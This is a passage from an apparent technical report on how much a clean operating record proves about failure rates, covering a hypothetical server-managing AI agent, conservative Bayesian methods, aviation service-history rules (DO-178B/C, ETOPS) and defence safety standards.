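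Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the owner had reason to believe before she saw the log.

Suppose one of the changes had failed. The upper bound is then the failure rate at which a record with *at most* one failure would occur only 5 per cent of the time. If *m* is the expected number of failures at that rate, the chance of none is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is *m*e⁻ᵐ. Setting e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*) equal to 0.05 gives *m* = 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/*n*, or 2.4 in 10,000 for the company. The agent would need about 11,300 more changes without a failure, or three and a half months' work, to bring the bound back to 1.5 in 10,000.

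Turned round, the two formulas give the length of record that each claim needs:

| Claim: no more than one failure in | Changes needed, none failed | Time at the company's pace | Changes needed, one failed | Time at the company's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 weeks | 4,700 | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 9 months | 47,000 | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | nearly 8 years | 474,000 | 12 years |
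| 1,000,000 | 3 million | 77 years | 4.7 million | 122 years |

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still allow this agent to cause a $2 million outage about every two and a half years, so claiming that rate isn't extravagant. The company would still need nearly eight years of clean operation to support the claim. Accepting 90 per cent confidence instead of 95 would only shorten that to six years.

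These are best cases, which hold only if failures are independent, the company notices all of them, and the agent, its tasks and its reviewers stay the same. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, also gives credit for operating records only under certain conditions.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

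Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system against a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

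One obvious short cut is to run the tests faster than real life. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could meet the same target in 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A company could likewise run a rarely used agent function thousands of times on copies of its servers. But somebody has to decide whether each result was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than the run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

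Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Returns diminish quickly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for a small experimental program and found that it would reach their target after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

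Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the safeguard's failures are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Suppose tests show that the server agent proposes a disastrous deletion once in 1,000 changes, and that the automatic block misses one disastrous deletion in 1,000. Each figure takes only a few thousand trials to support, but multiplying them to get one disaster in a million assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each received a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Anthropic's testers and its automated check likewise tended to miss the same dangerous commands. To show that joint failures are rare enough, the company would have to observe the agent and the block working together, which requires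 the same long test as before.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record means for the future, using Bayesian statistics, which turns a belief held beforehand (the prior) into an updated belief (the posterior) in the light of data. They began with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After a clean period of length *t*₀, this observer's probability of a further clean period of length *t* is

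*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When the past and future periods are equally long, the probability that the future period will also be clean is one half. After six clean months, the server agent therefore has an even chance of another six, a one in three chance of a clean year, and a 9 per cent chance of five clean years. Establishing an even chance of a billion clean hours would require observing that many clean hours first.

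Littlewood and Strigini concede that such total ignorance is "rather unrealistic". An engineer usually knows something about how a system was built. They therefore worked backwards from the desired conclusion to what an observer must have believed before the test. In their example, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, without failure, and then gives it an even chance of running a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, she must already have put the chance at 45.8 per cent before the test. The test raised her estimate by about four percentage points, so nearly all of her confidence came from something other than the test.

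Their solution is to avoid needing such low failure rates. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide any further reduction in risk. The server company has the same option. With the holding area for deleted files, a bad deletion would mean an hour's work, and a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be good enough. Four weeks of records without a bad deletion could support that claim.

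Later writers often say the 1993 paper set a general limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini denied this in 2011. They said the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for, and they called it "absurd" to claim the same limit for all systems.

### Do software faults have a failure rate at all?

All of this treats failure as a matter of chance, which some engineers reject for software because a program doesn't wear out as a pump does. Its faults are there from the first day, and it does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. On this view a program is either correct or incorrect, and a figure such as "1.5 failures in 10,000" is meaningless. *MIL-STD-882E* comes close to this position by leaving failure rates out of its software matrix.

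Butler and Finelli agree that software by itself is either correct or incorrect, but they reply that its inputs are random. Suppose the server agent always deletes the wrong files when two folders have the same name, and never otherwise. That fault isn't random. But if one task in 5,000 involves two such folders, the agent fails on average once in 5,000 tasks, and the owner can't predict which task will fail next. An agent built on a language model may add randomness of its own, because such models commonly choose among likely words by chance.

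The reply shows that a failure rate exists, but the rate depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions the system meets and how often it meets each. If the company reorganises its servers and duplicate folder names become ten times as common, the failure rate rises tenfold even though the agent has not changed. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

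The dispute was still going on in 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini wrote that some practitioners they respected were "dead set against" using probabilities for design faults. These critics thought the numbers were impossible to obtain and tempted people to delude themselves, and they wanted better engineering practices instead. Others agreed that the numbers were impossible to obtain, but used this to defend the existing aviation rules, which prescribe practices without requiring a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two camps disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about frequencies. They count it as a benefit of the method that an honest calculation can show little ground for confidence before a system enters service.

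That seems right, but the critics' worry about self-delusion still applies to anyone who quotes a bound without stating the conditions it depends on.

### Adding a belief without inventing one

The 3/*n* formula uses only the log, so it leaves out other evidence, such as tests of the agent on copies of the company's servers or a line-by-line check of the automatic block. Bayesian statistics can include that evidence, but an ordinary calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has such detailed beliefs, so people tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few failures or none, the result may depend more on that curve than on the data.

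Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. With the server agent's numbers, it goes like this:

1. **State a partial belief.** Before looking at the log, the owner says that she is, for instance, 90 per cent sure that the agent meets a design goal of 1 failure in 100,000. She says nothing about how the probability spreads out within that 90 per cent or the other 10.
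2. **Choose the claim.** She wants to know how confident she can be that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.
3. **Find the worst prior that fits.** Countless distributions agree with her statement. For a clean record, the one that supports her claim least puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000, because that is the good rate least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 10,000, because that is the bad rate most likely to produce one.
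4. **Update on the record.** With belief *b*, goal *g* and claimed rate *p*, her confidence after *n* clean changes is

*b*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*b*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

No other prior that fits her stated belief gives a lower answer. After 19,400 clean changes, the good rate would have produced this record with a probability of 82 per cent and the bad one with a probability of 14 per cent. Her confidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.82 divided by (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.14), or 98 per cent. Other starting beliefs give very different results:

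| Belief beforehand that the goal is met | Confidence in "below 1 in 10,000" after the log | Clean changes needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 85% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 39% | 57,100 |

The 3/*n* formula requires 30,000 clean changes for the same claim, so a strong prior belief cuts the number needed by more than two thirds, and a weak one nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the classical formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

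Earlier versions of the method dealt only with clean records. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records that contain failures, which greatly increase the mileage needed to support a claim. To support a claim of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles with one fatality on record, the assessor with the 90 per cent belief needs 3.88 billion miles, whereas a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives 1.15 billion. The fatality changes the worst case, because the good car that least fits the record is now an almost perfect one. Even one fatality would be extraordinary for such a car, so the fatality counts heavily against the car's being good.

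The same thing happens with the server agent. Suppose the owner holds the 90 per cent belief and thinks no agent could do better than 1 failure in 10 million. One failure then raises the number of changes she needs from 8,300 to about 77,000, or two years' work. The classical formula requires only 47,000 after one failure, so her strong belief no longer reduces the number she needs.

Her conclusion therefore depends on whether she can justify the 90 per cent, and the enthusiasm of the team that built the agent doesn't justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the share of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be sound, discounted for doubts about the data. A short list of successes is weak evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should give the next one a probability of success of (*n*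 + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight earlier agents that all met the goal would give 9/10, but the company would have to know that each had a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. By the 3/*n* formula, that takes 300,000 clean changes for each agent.

With this belief alone, the method can't support a claim of any rate lower than the design goal, however much clean operation there is.

### When failures come in clusters

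The independence assumption is doubtful for agents because mistakes tend to cluster within a session. The 19,400 changes came from 400 sessions of about 48 changes each.

Survey statisticians correct for this by counting *n* observations as about *n*/(1 + *r*(*k* − 1)) independent ones, where *k* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With a correlation of 0.1, the company's record is equivalent to about 3,400 independent changes, and the bound rises from 1.5 to 8.9 in 10,000. With a correlation of 1, the record would be equivalent to only 400 independent changes, one for each session.

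This correction is rough because its formula is for the precision of averages, not for bounds on events that haven't happened. The 0.1 is also a guess, because a log without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. But the correction shows that a modest correlation can reduce the company's evidence by more than four fifths.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes doubt about whether tests are independent in the calculation. In its model, a success or failure can make the same result more likely on the next test. The assessor states how probable she thinks this positive correlation is, and the method again finds the worst prior consistent with her stated beliefs.

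In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, she can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If she allows a 0.35 per cent probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises about 2,100-fold, to 1 in 10. The bound is this high because her evidence hasn't excluded the rather far-fetched possibility that bad software happened to receive a long run of inputs it could handle, and it is not a prediction that the software will fail one time in ten.

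More strangely, further success can reduce her confidence. Take the owner who is 90 per cent sure of the design goal, and let her give a 1 per cent probability to positive correlation. By Salako and Zhao's formula, her confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 changes like this:

| Clean changes | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 19,400 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 38% |

Even a good agent, failing once in 100,000 changes, should have failed about five times in 500,000. A record with no failures begins to look suspect, because the tasks may all have been easy or nobody may be recording the failures. Confidence can then collapse, but it doesn't if the software might be completely free of faults, which Salako and Zhao consider plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for the machine learning in a car. A few failures can also strengthen the evidence, because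 they show that the tests can produce failures and that somebody notices them.

For the company's current record the effect is small, and with 1 per cent of doubt the owner loses only one percentage point. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence sometimes does little harm and sometimes a great deal, and they recommend checking case by case.

### When the log misses failures or describes them badly

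Under-recording is easier to calculate and perhaps more likely. Later corrections are recorded in other systems, so a serious failure may never appear in the agent's log. If the log captures only a share *s* of serious failures, a log that shows none is compatible with a serious failure rate of up to 3/(*sn*). If it captures one in five, the company's bound is 15/19,400, or 7.7 in 10,000.

| Assumption | Bound per 10,000 changes | Serious failures a year at the bound |
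|---|---|---|
| Independent changes, every failure recorded | 1.5 | 6 |
| One failure in five recorded | 7.7 | 30 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within sessions | 8.9 | 35 |
| Both | 44 | 170 |

The last row probably overstates the problem, because when failures come in clusters, there are more chances for at least one to reach the log.

The company can measure the share with a seeded test, causing 20 harmless but realistic failures on copies of its servers, letting the staff deal with them in the usual way, and counting how many are logged. If 4 of the 20 were, the estimate would be one in five, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 6 to 44 per cent, and the bound could be from 3.5 to 27 in 10,000. Improving the recording would be a better use of time than refining the estimate, because if every failure reached the log, a clean record one fifth as long would support the same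 claim.

A log can also record that something failed without recording how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that there was one, using conservative Bayesian inference for both.

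With no failures on record, all the assessors need the same number of clean decisions, whether or not they would know a failure's type. After one failure, the numbers they need differ. In one case the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure concludes that about 10 billion further successes will restore her 95 per cent confidence. One who knows it needs about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many, assuming she can justify a minimum rate, however small, for each type of failure. If she can't, no number of successes is enough, because she can't rule out that a good monitor would never make this kind of mistake, which would mean that this monitor isn't a good one.

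The assessor with the vaguer log used the most cautious prior available to her, but her result was still too optimistic because the method's guarantee covers only the evidence she gave it. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of failure types that could produce the total, and using the lowest.

They don't model wrong labels or uncertain counts, so their results can't replace the correction for unrecorded failures. They do describe a problem that also applies to the server company's 600 refusals. When a monitor intervenes and nothing bad follows, the intervention may not have been necessary. To find out, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. Likewise, a refused change could have caused a disaster or been a routine patch, and the company can find out only by running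 it on a copy of the server as it was that day.

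## How does civil aviation give credit for service history?

Testing can't establish the very low failure rates expected of airliners, so regulators judge flight software mainly by how its developers wrote and checked it. A good operating record can replace part of that work, but only under conditions that few records meet. For engines, by contrast, the operating record helps determine how far from an airport an aircraft may fly.

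### Software levels and the alternative method

RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, issued the software standard DO-178B in December 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in December 2011. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The effect is catastrophic for level A, hazardous for B, major for C and minor for D, while level E software has no effect on safety if it fails. The levels are assurance grades, like the criticality index in *MIL-STD-882E*. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for level A, such as showing that the code follows the planned architecture, and fewer for each level below it.

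The US regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets the regulations.

DO-178B lists service history among a few "alternative methods" of meeting some objectives. It defines service history as a continuous period in which the software runs in a known environment and somebody records its successive failures. The usual applicant is a manufacturer that wants to reuse software written for another industry, for a less critical job or to an older standard. It has to propose the method in its certification plan and get the regulator's agreement. Six things determine whether the regulator should accept the argument:

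- control over which version of the software ran where and when
- how well the problem reports captured what went wrong
- whether the software is stable and mature
- whether the old environment is relevant to the new one
- the actual error rates
- the effect of any modifications

DO-178C adds the length of the history as a seventh condition, according to *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study by the electronics company Thales for the FAA. Neither edition gives numbers for any of these conditions, so each applicant negotiates them with the regulator.

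The condition about error rates is hard to reconcile with the rest of DO-178B. The committee that prepared the standard looked for a way to estimate the probability of errors remaining after checking, and concluded that no available method deserved enough confidence. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in their *Software Service History Handbook* for the FAA, call the result a "virtual moratorium" on using software reliability figures to satisfy the standard. Yet a service history argument is largely about how many errors remain. Ferrell and Ferrell think the committee avoided the contradiction by letting regulators judge the history qualitatively.

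Even an excellent history covers only part of the standard. The 66 objectives fall into six areas, and Ferrell and Ferrell find that service history gives evidence about two of them. The evidence about problem reporting and version control is direct. Because use in service resembles several kinds of testing, service history also gives some evidence about verification, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the objectives. It gives no evidence about how the developers planned the software, designed it, assured its quality or dealt with the regulator. Two groups of specialists tried to draw up tables showing which objectives a manufacturer could exchange for service history, but the wider aviation community didn't accept them.

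### Did the failures reach the record?

Ferrell and Ferrell turn the conditions into worksheets with four groups of questions, on problem reporting, operation, environment and time. The questions about problem reporting would apply equally well to the server agent's log. Users who find a way around a problem often stop reporting it. Some vendors record only the first report of each problem, or leave out problems their own staff find. A vendor may also fix a minor problem that affects many customers before a dangerous one that affects a few. Some programs cannot detect their own errors, so they continue with wrong results and nobody has anything to report.

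A patch splits a program's service history between versions. Suppose 100 sites each run a program for 1,000 hours after the vendor issues a patch, but only 30 of them install it. The patched version then has 30,000 hours of history, not 100,000. The handbook allows a manufacturer to add up the hours of different versions only if each is clearly similar to the version it intends to use.

Problem reports can also be evidence of how well the vendor maintains the software. If reports jump after each new release, the vendor probably isn't testing its changes well. If the same fault keeps coming back, the vendor's repair process is weak. A count of failures per hour would not reveal either pattern.

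Fourteen years later, Mutuel and colleagues found that airlines and repair shops still had difficulty collecting usable data. Airlines want their aircraft back in service quickly, so a shop may replace a whole set of components without finding out which one failed. The airline's report may also leave out the flight hours, so the manufacturer can count failures but can't calculate a failure rate. Such gaps are hard to fill later, and the study recommends deciding what to record during product design.

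### Was the old job the same as the new one?

Questions about operation concern what the software did, in which modes, and with what people and procedures around it. Ferrell and Ferrell's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and included a function for aligning the guidance platform. The function was set to run for 50 seconds to suit a launch sequence that nobody used any more. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and the function produced an error that the software couldn't handle. The backup processor shut down, the primary processor failed too, and the rocket turned so far out of line with the airflow that its boosters broke away.

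Ariane 4's record was genuine, but it came from Ariane 4's flight path, so more successful Ariane 4 launches wouldn't have revealed the problem. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, engineers should either have stopped the function at lift-off or analysed how flight operations and the normal range of values differed between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5.

The amount of relevant history can therefore be much smaller than the total. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine a program with 10,000 copies in use, of which only 10 do work similar to the proposed job. Suppose each copy has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. By the 3/*n* formula, the full 10 million hours would support a claim of no more than 3 failures in 10 million hours. But only the 10 relevant copies' 10,000 hours count, and they support a claim of no more than 3 failures in 10,000 hours, a limit 1,000 times higher.

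The history should also include abnormal conditions, because backup modes and error handling are the parts least likely to have run. If they didn't run, the manufacturer has to test them separately. A record from a less critical job needs particular care, because people there may not have worried about the kinds of error that matter in the new job.

Questions of environment concern the computer and the system around the software. An example is the Patriot, a US air-defence system that failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War of 1991. Its designers had expected it to defend against aircraft for hours at a time, but at Dhahran it was guarding against missiles and had been running for days. Its clock drifted slightly as it ran, and the accumulated error eventually severely impaired its defences. Ferrell and Ferrell think this would have been harder to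 foresee than the Ariane failure, because the software behaved as its specification required and became wrong only when its users changed its job.

The Patriot case also shows that hours of operation aren't interchangeable. A thousand 10-hour runs make 10,000 hours of service history, but they provide no evidence about the eleventh hour of a run. A fault that builds up over time could stay hidden no matter how many short runs the manufacturer added.

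Small differences can matter too. Mutuel and colleagues describe a unit with two redundant inputs, where the old aircraft used one and the new aircraft used the other. The inputs are supposed to be equivalent, but they may activate different software, so somebody has to analyse or test the change. Other changes may not matter. For example, replacing a resistor may give a circuit board a new part number without affecting the relevance of its service history.

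Both disasters also raise the question of which faults to count. Mutuel and colleagues recommend including a fault in the software's failure rate only if the software itself is wrong, not if it correctly followed a bad requirement. That makes sense for measuring the quality of the programming, but it could leave the Dhahran failure out of the Patriot software's failure rate, which would mislead anyone assessing the safety of the whole system.

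### What should the clock measure, and when should it restart?

Hours are often the wrong unit for measuring service history. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that a long history is valuable only because it makes it more likely that every necessary function has run correctly. For software that works only during landing, the manufacturer should count landings, because a long flight gives that software little exercise. If flights last five hours and the landing function runs for six minutes of each, a million flight hours contain 200,000 landings and only 20,000 hours of the function's running time.

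The server agent's owner has a similar choice. Her log contains 19,400 changes, but if only about 155 of them were irreversible, only those count as a history of irreversible actions. With no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate for such actions is about 1.9 per cent, compared with 0.015 per cent for changes in general.

The period must also be continuous, so that a manufacturer can't leave out months when the software malfunctioned or wasn't used. DO-178B doesn't specify whether all errors count equally toward the error rate. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest that a few safety errors should count more than many harmless ones. They are surely right, but the manufacturer and the regulator still have to agree on a method of weighting errors.

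A more serious gap is that DO-178B doesn't specify whether a manufacturer that repairs a dangerous fault should keep adding to the old total of hours or start again from zero. Ferrell and Ferrell note that some statistical models restart the count after a major change because the software is no longer the same, while others keep the old data and adjust for the change.

Restarting the count of service hours after a repair can greatly change the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a program runs for 60,000 hours and fails dangerously once. The manufacturer repairs the fault, and the program runs for another 20,000 hours without trouble. Counting all the hours gives one failure in 80,000 hours, and an upper bound of about 5.9 failures per 100,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence. Counting only the hours since the repair gives no failures in 20,000 hours, and the bound rises to 15 per 100,000.

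Restarting the clock is the stricter rule only until the repaired version has run for about 103,000 hours without a failure. After that, it gives the lower of the two bounds, because it discards the failure along with the earlier hours. A manufacturer that could choose its rule after seeing the results would count the old record at first and discard it later, so the rule should be settled before anything fails.

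Neither rule is right in every case. Keeping the old hours assumes that the repair affected nothing else, while restarting the count treats them as worthless even if the repair changed only a tiny part of the code. It is more useful to ask, as Ferrell and Ferrell do in their worksheet, whether there is enough data since the last safety repair to show that it worked and that no new safety problem has appeared. A company that replaces the model inside its agent must also choose whether to keep the old hours or restart the count, but it knows much less about what the replacement changed.

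There was no agreement on how long the total service history should be either. In the discussions Ferrell and Ferrell reviewed, specialists generally assumed that stricter levels need longer histories. But their companion *Software Service History Report* (2002) describes how one committee tried to set a minimum for each level and gave up because the proposals came from software reliability, a field some members considered immature.

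### A proposal for minimum hours

In 2016, Mutuel and colleagues tried to make the existing approach usable by turning it into decision diagrams, with questions about criticality, novelty, complexity, environment and data quality. A negative answer at any point should make the manufacturer reconsider using the service history. Most paths through the diagrams end with the manufacturer discarding it, and the study limits the approach to level D, where failures have only minor effects. Even at that level, the industry was using only the records of electronic hardware, so the study contains no real example of a software history.

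At stricter levels, some objectives are almost impossible to meet from service history. At level A, for example, developers must show by testing that each condition in a branching decision can change the result on its own. A log of successful flights doesn't show which conditions the software encountered, let alone whether each one affected the result.

The study therefore proposes an alternative that treats the product as a closed box and gives a minimum period of service for each level. The period comes from a formula in which *P* is the highest acceptable probability, per flight hour, of the outcome to be avoided, and *C* is the reused part's contribution to that outcome. The part must fail no more than once in *C*/*P* hours.

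The table compares the proposed minimums with what that many clean hours would support by the 3/*n* formula:

| Level | Worst effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Proposed minimum, in flight hours | Bound after that many clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | more than 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | more than 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
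| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | more than 100 | 3 in 100 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | more than 1 | 3 per hour |

In every row, the failure rate that the clean record can establish is 3,000 times the acceptable rate. A factor of 1,000 comes from *C*. A minimum of a million hours and an acceptable rate of one in a billion imply that *C* is 1/1,000, and the other rows imply the same value. This amounts to assuming that only one in 1,000 failures of the reused part leads to the feared outcome, because something else in the aircraft deals with the other 999. The remaining factor of 3 arises because a clean record of a million hours is too short to establish the target of one failure per million hours with 95 per cent confidence.

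So a million clean hours could be enough for level A if the manufacturer had good evidence for the figure of 1 in 1,000 and accepted somewhat less confidence than usual. Mutuel and colleagues concede that *C* is hard to derive, and that a regulator might reject the claim even if a manufacturer produced a value. They had no relevant statistics on design faults, so they assumed that these are as frequent as random hardware failures. If design faults are more common, the minimums are too short.

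The lower rows are even harder to defend as statistics. One hour of operation is barely a test, and a hundred hours is about four days. A server agent that had run day and night for six months would meet the minimum hours for level C more than 40 times over. The proposal also requires a description of the system, in more detail for stricter levels, and an analysis of how severe the part's failures could be. These requirements provide most of the assurance. The minimum periods are better understood as a check that the product has been in real use than as proof of a failure rate.

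Ferrell and Ferrell had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They knew of no commercially accepted reliability model that could realistically support a figure near one in a billion. Instead, they suggested limiting what a doubtful component can do. Engineers can separate it from critical functions, put a "wrapper" around it that checks its inputs and blocks unneeded features, or use an independent monitor to detect implausible results. They warn that such protection also makes a system more complex, which can reduce safety. They think service history may be the wrong method for the most critical systems.

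### What the FAA does with a usage record

Neither the 2002 handbook nor the 2016 study is FAA policy. The FAA's 2017 guidance gives usage history a more modest role when a manufacturer wants to reuse software that the FAA approved under an older edition of the standard. The manufacturer must look for safety-related problems in earlier installations, including official orders to correct a defect and open problem reports that could affect safety in the new aircraft. It must have a plan to resolve any such problems and must correct related weaknesses in its development process before it reuses the software.

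Next, the manufacturer compares the software's old level with the level the new job requires. For example, software approved at level 2 under the earlier DO-178A is acceptable for levels B, C and D, but not for A. If the old level is too low, the guidance requires the manufacturer to bring the development work up to standard, and doesn't give a number of clean flight hours that would be accepted instead. If the software passes both checks and needs no modification, its original approval can carry over. If it needs modification, the manufacturer has to analyse what the change could affect and repeat the necessary checks.

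Bad history can therefore stop a reuse, while good history only lets the manufacturer proceed to the next question.

A manufacturer can still propose service history as an alternative method under DO-178C, but the FAA will probably review the project more closely. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), written for its own staff, list the factors that affect the number and breadth of a project's reviews. These include any issue under section 12 of DO-178C, which contains the alternative methods, and the use of new technology. Both factors would presumably apply if a manufacturer sought credit for the service history of a machine-learning system.

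### How twin-engine aircraft earn longer routes

Aviation regulators rely much more on operating records when they decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. If one engine stops, the aircraft has to reach a runway using the other. The basic US rule keeps twins within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at their one-engine speed. Airlines that want to cross oceans by shorter routes need approval for extended operations, or ETOPS, which sets a longer maximum diversion time.

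An aircraft type can qualify through its service record under Appendix K to part 25 of the US aviation regulations. The worldwide fleet with that combination of aircraft and engine must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours. Its rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over the latest 12 months, must also be low enough for the diversion time that the manufacturer wants:

| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns expected in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
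|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The regulation allows some flexibility if the manufacturer identifies corrections that would bring the rate down. It also requires an investigation of the causes of shutdowns, so the count isn't the only evidence. An aircraft can also qualify without a service record. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with approval for 180 minutes, based on its design and an extensive test programme.

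A rough calculation shows why the permitted diversion time depends on the shutdown rate. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of two engines stops in a given hour is about 4 in 100,000. If the diversion takes three hours, the chance that the other engine also stops is about 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 2.4 in a billion per flight hour that both engines stop. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the same diversion would be about six times as risky. The 2.4-in-a-billion figure is close to the one-in-a-billion range that no software test can demonstrate, but it comes from a shutdown rate that a fleet can measure in ordinary service.

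Monitoring continues after approval. If an airline's 12-month engine shutdown rate exceeds 0.05, 0.03 or 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on its diversion time, it must review its operations for common causes and report to the FAA. Exceeding the limit doesn't automatically reduce the diversion time, which is reasonable because a small fleet's rate varies widely by chance. Suppose an airline with a limit of 0.03 flies 80,000 engine-hours a year, and its engines' true rate is 0.02. Three shutdowns in a year would exceed the limit, and three or more would occur by chance in about one year in five.

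The FAA can still shorten the permitted diversion time. In April 2018, it cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. Compressor blades in these engines could crack from vibration at high thrust. If one engine failed, the other would have to run at high thrust for hours on a long diversion, which would make it more likely to fail too. The two engines' failure probabilities therefore couldn't simply be multiplied, as the case for long diversions requires. The FAA acted on its understanding of this mechanism, without waiting for double failures to appear in the statistics.

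Engines suit this method better than software does. An engine shutdown is hard to overlook, and crews have to report it. Shutdowns happen often enough to measure but rarely cause accidents, because the aircraft can fly on the other engine. Many engine problems come from wear and from differences between individual parts, so the first few failures can give operators early warning about the rest of the fleet. Airlines also use the same engine in broadly similar ways, which makes it more reasonable to combine their operating hours.

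Copies of a program, by contrast, share the same design faults, so an input that causes one to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too. Ariane 5 had two guidance processors, but they ran the same software and failed for the same reason. If the server company used a second copy of the agent's model to check the first one's proposals, the two copies would probably be more like those processors than like two engines.

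## How do defence and industrial safety standards treat service history?

Civil aviation rarely accepts a clean service record in place of development work on software. The US military standard does not use such records to grade software. British defence standards treat service history as one possible part of a wider argument. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a table of the trouble-free hours needed for each grade.

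### Why a clean record doesn't change the US software grade

The original text of *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), explains that its software matrix has no failure rates because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on past data. Most software is specific to one application, and engineers can't estimate its reliability as they do for hardware.

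Hardware is different because a maker who has seen two of 1,000 pumps fail in a year can roughly predict how identical pumps will do in similar use. When such data are available and representative, the standard generally prefers them to verbal estimates of how likely a mishap is. Likelihood and severity together give a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The software criticality index uses the software's control instead of likelihood, and the Department of Defense warns readers not to confuse the index with the risk level.

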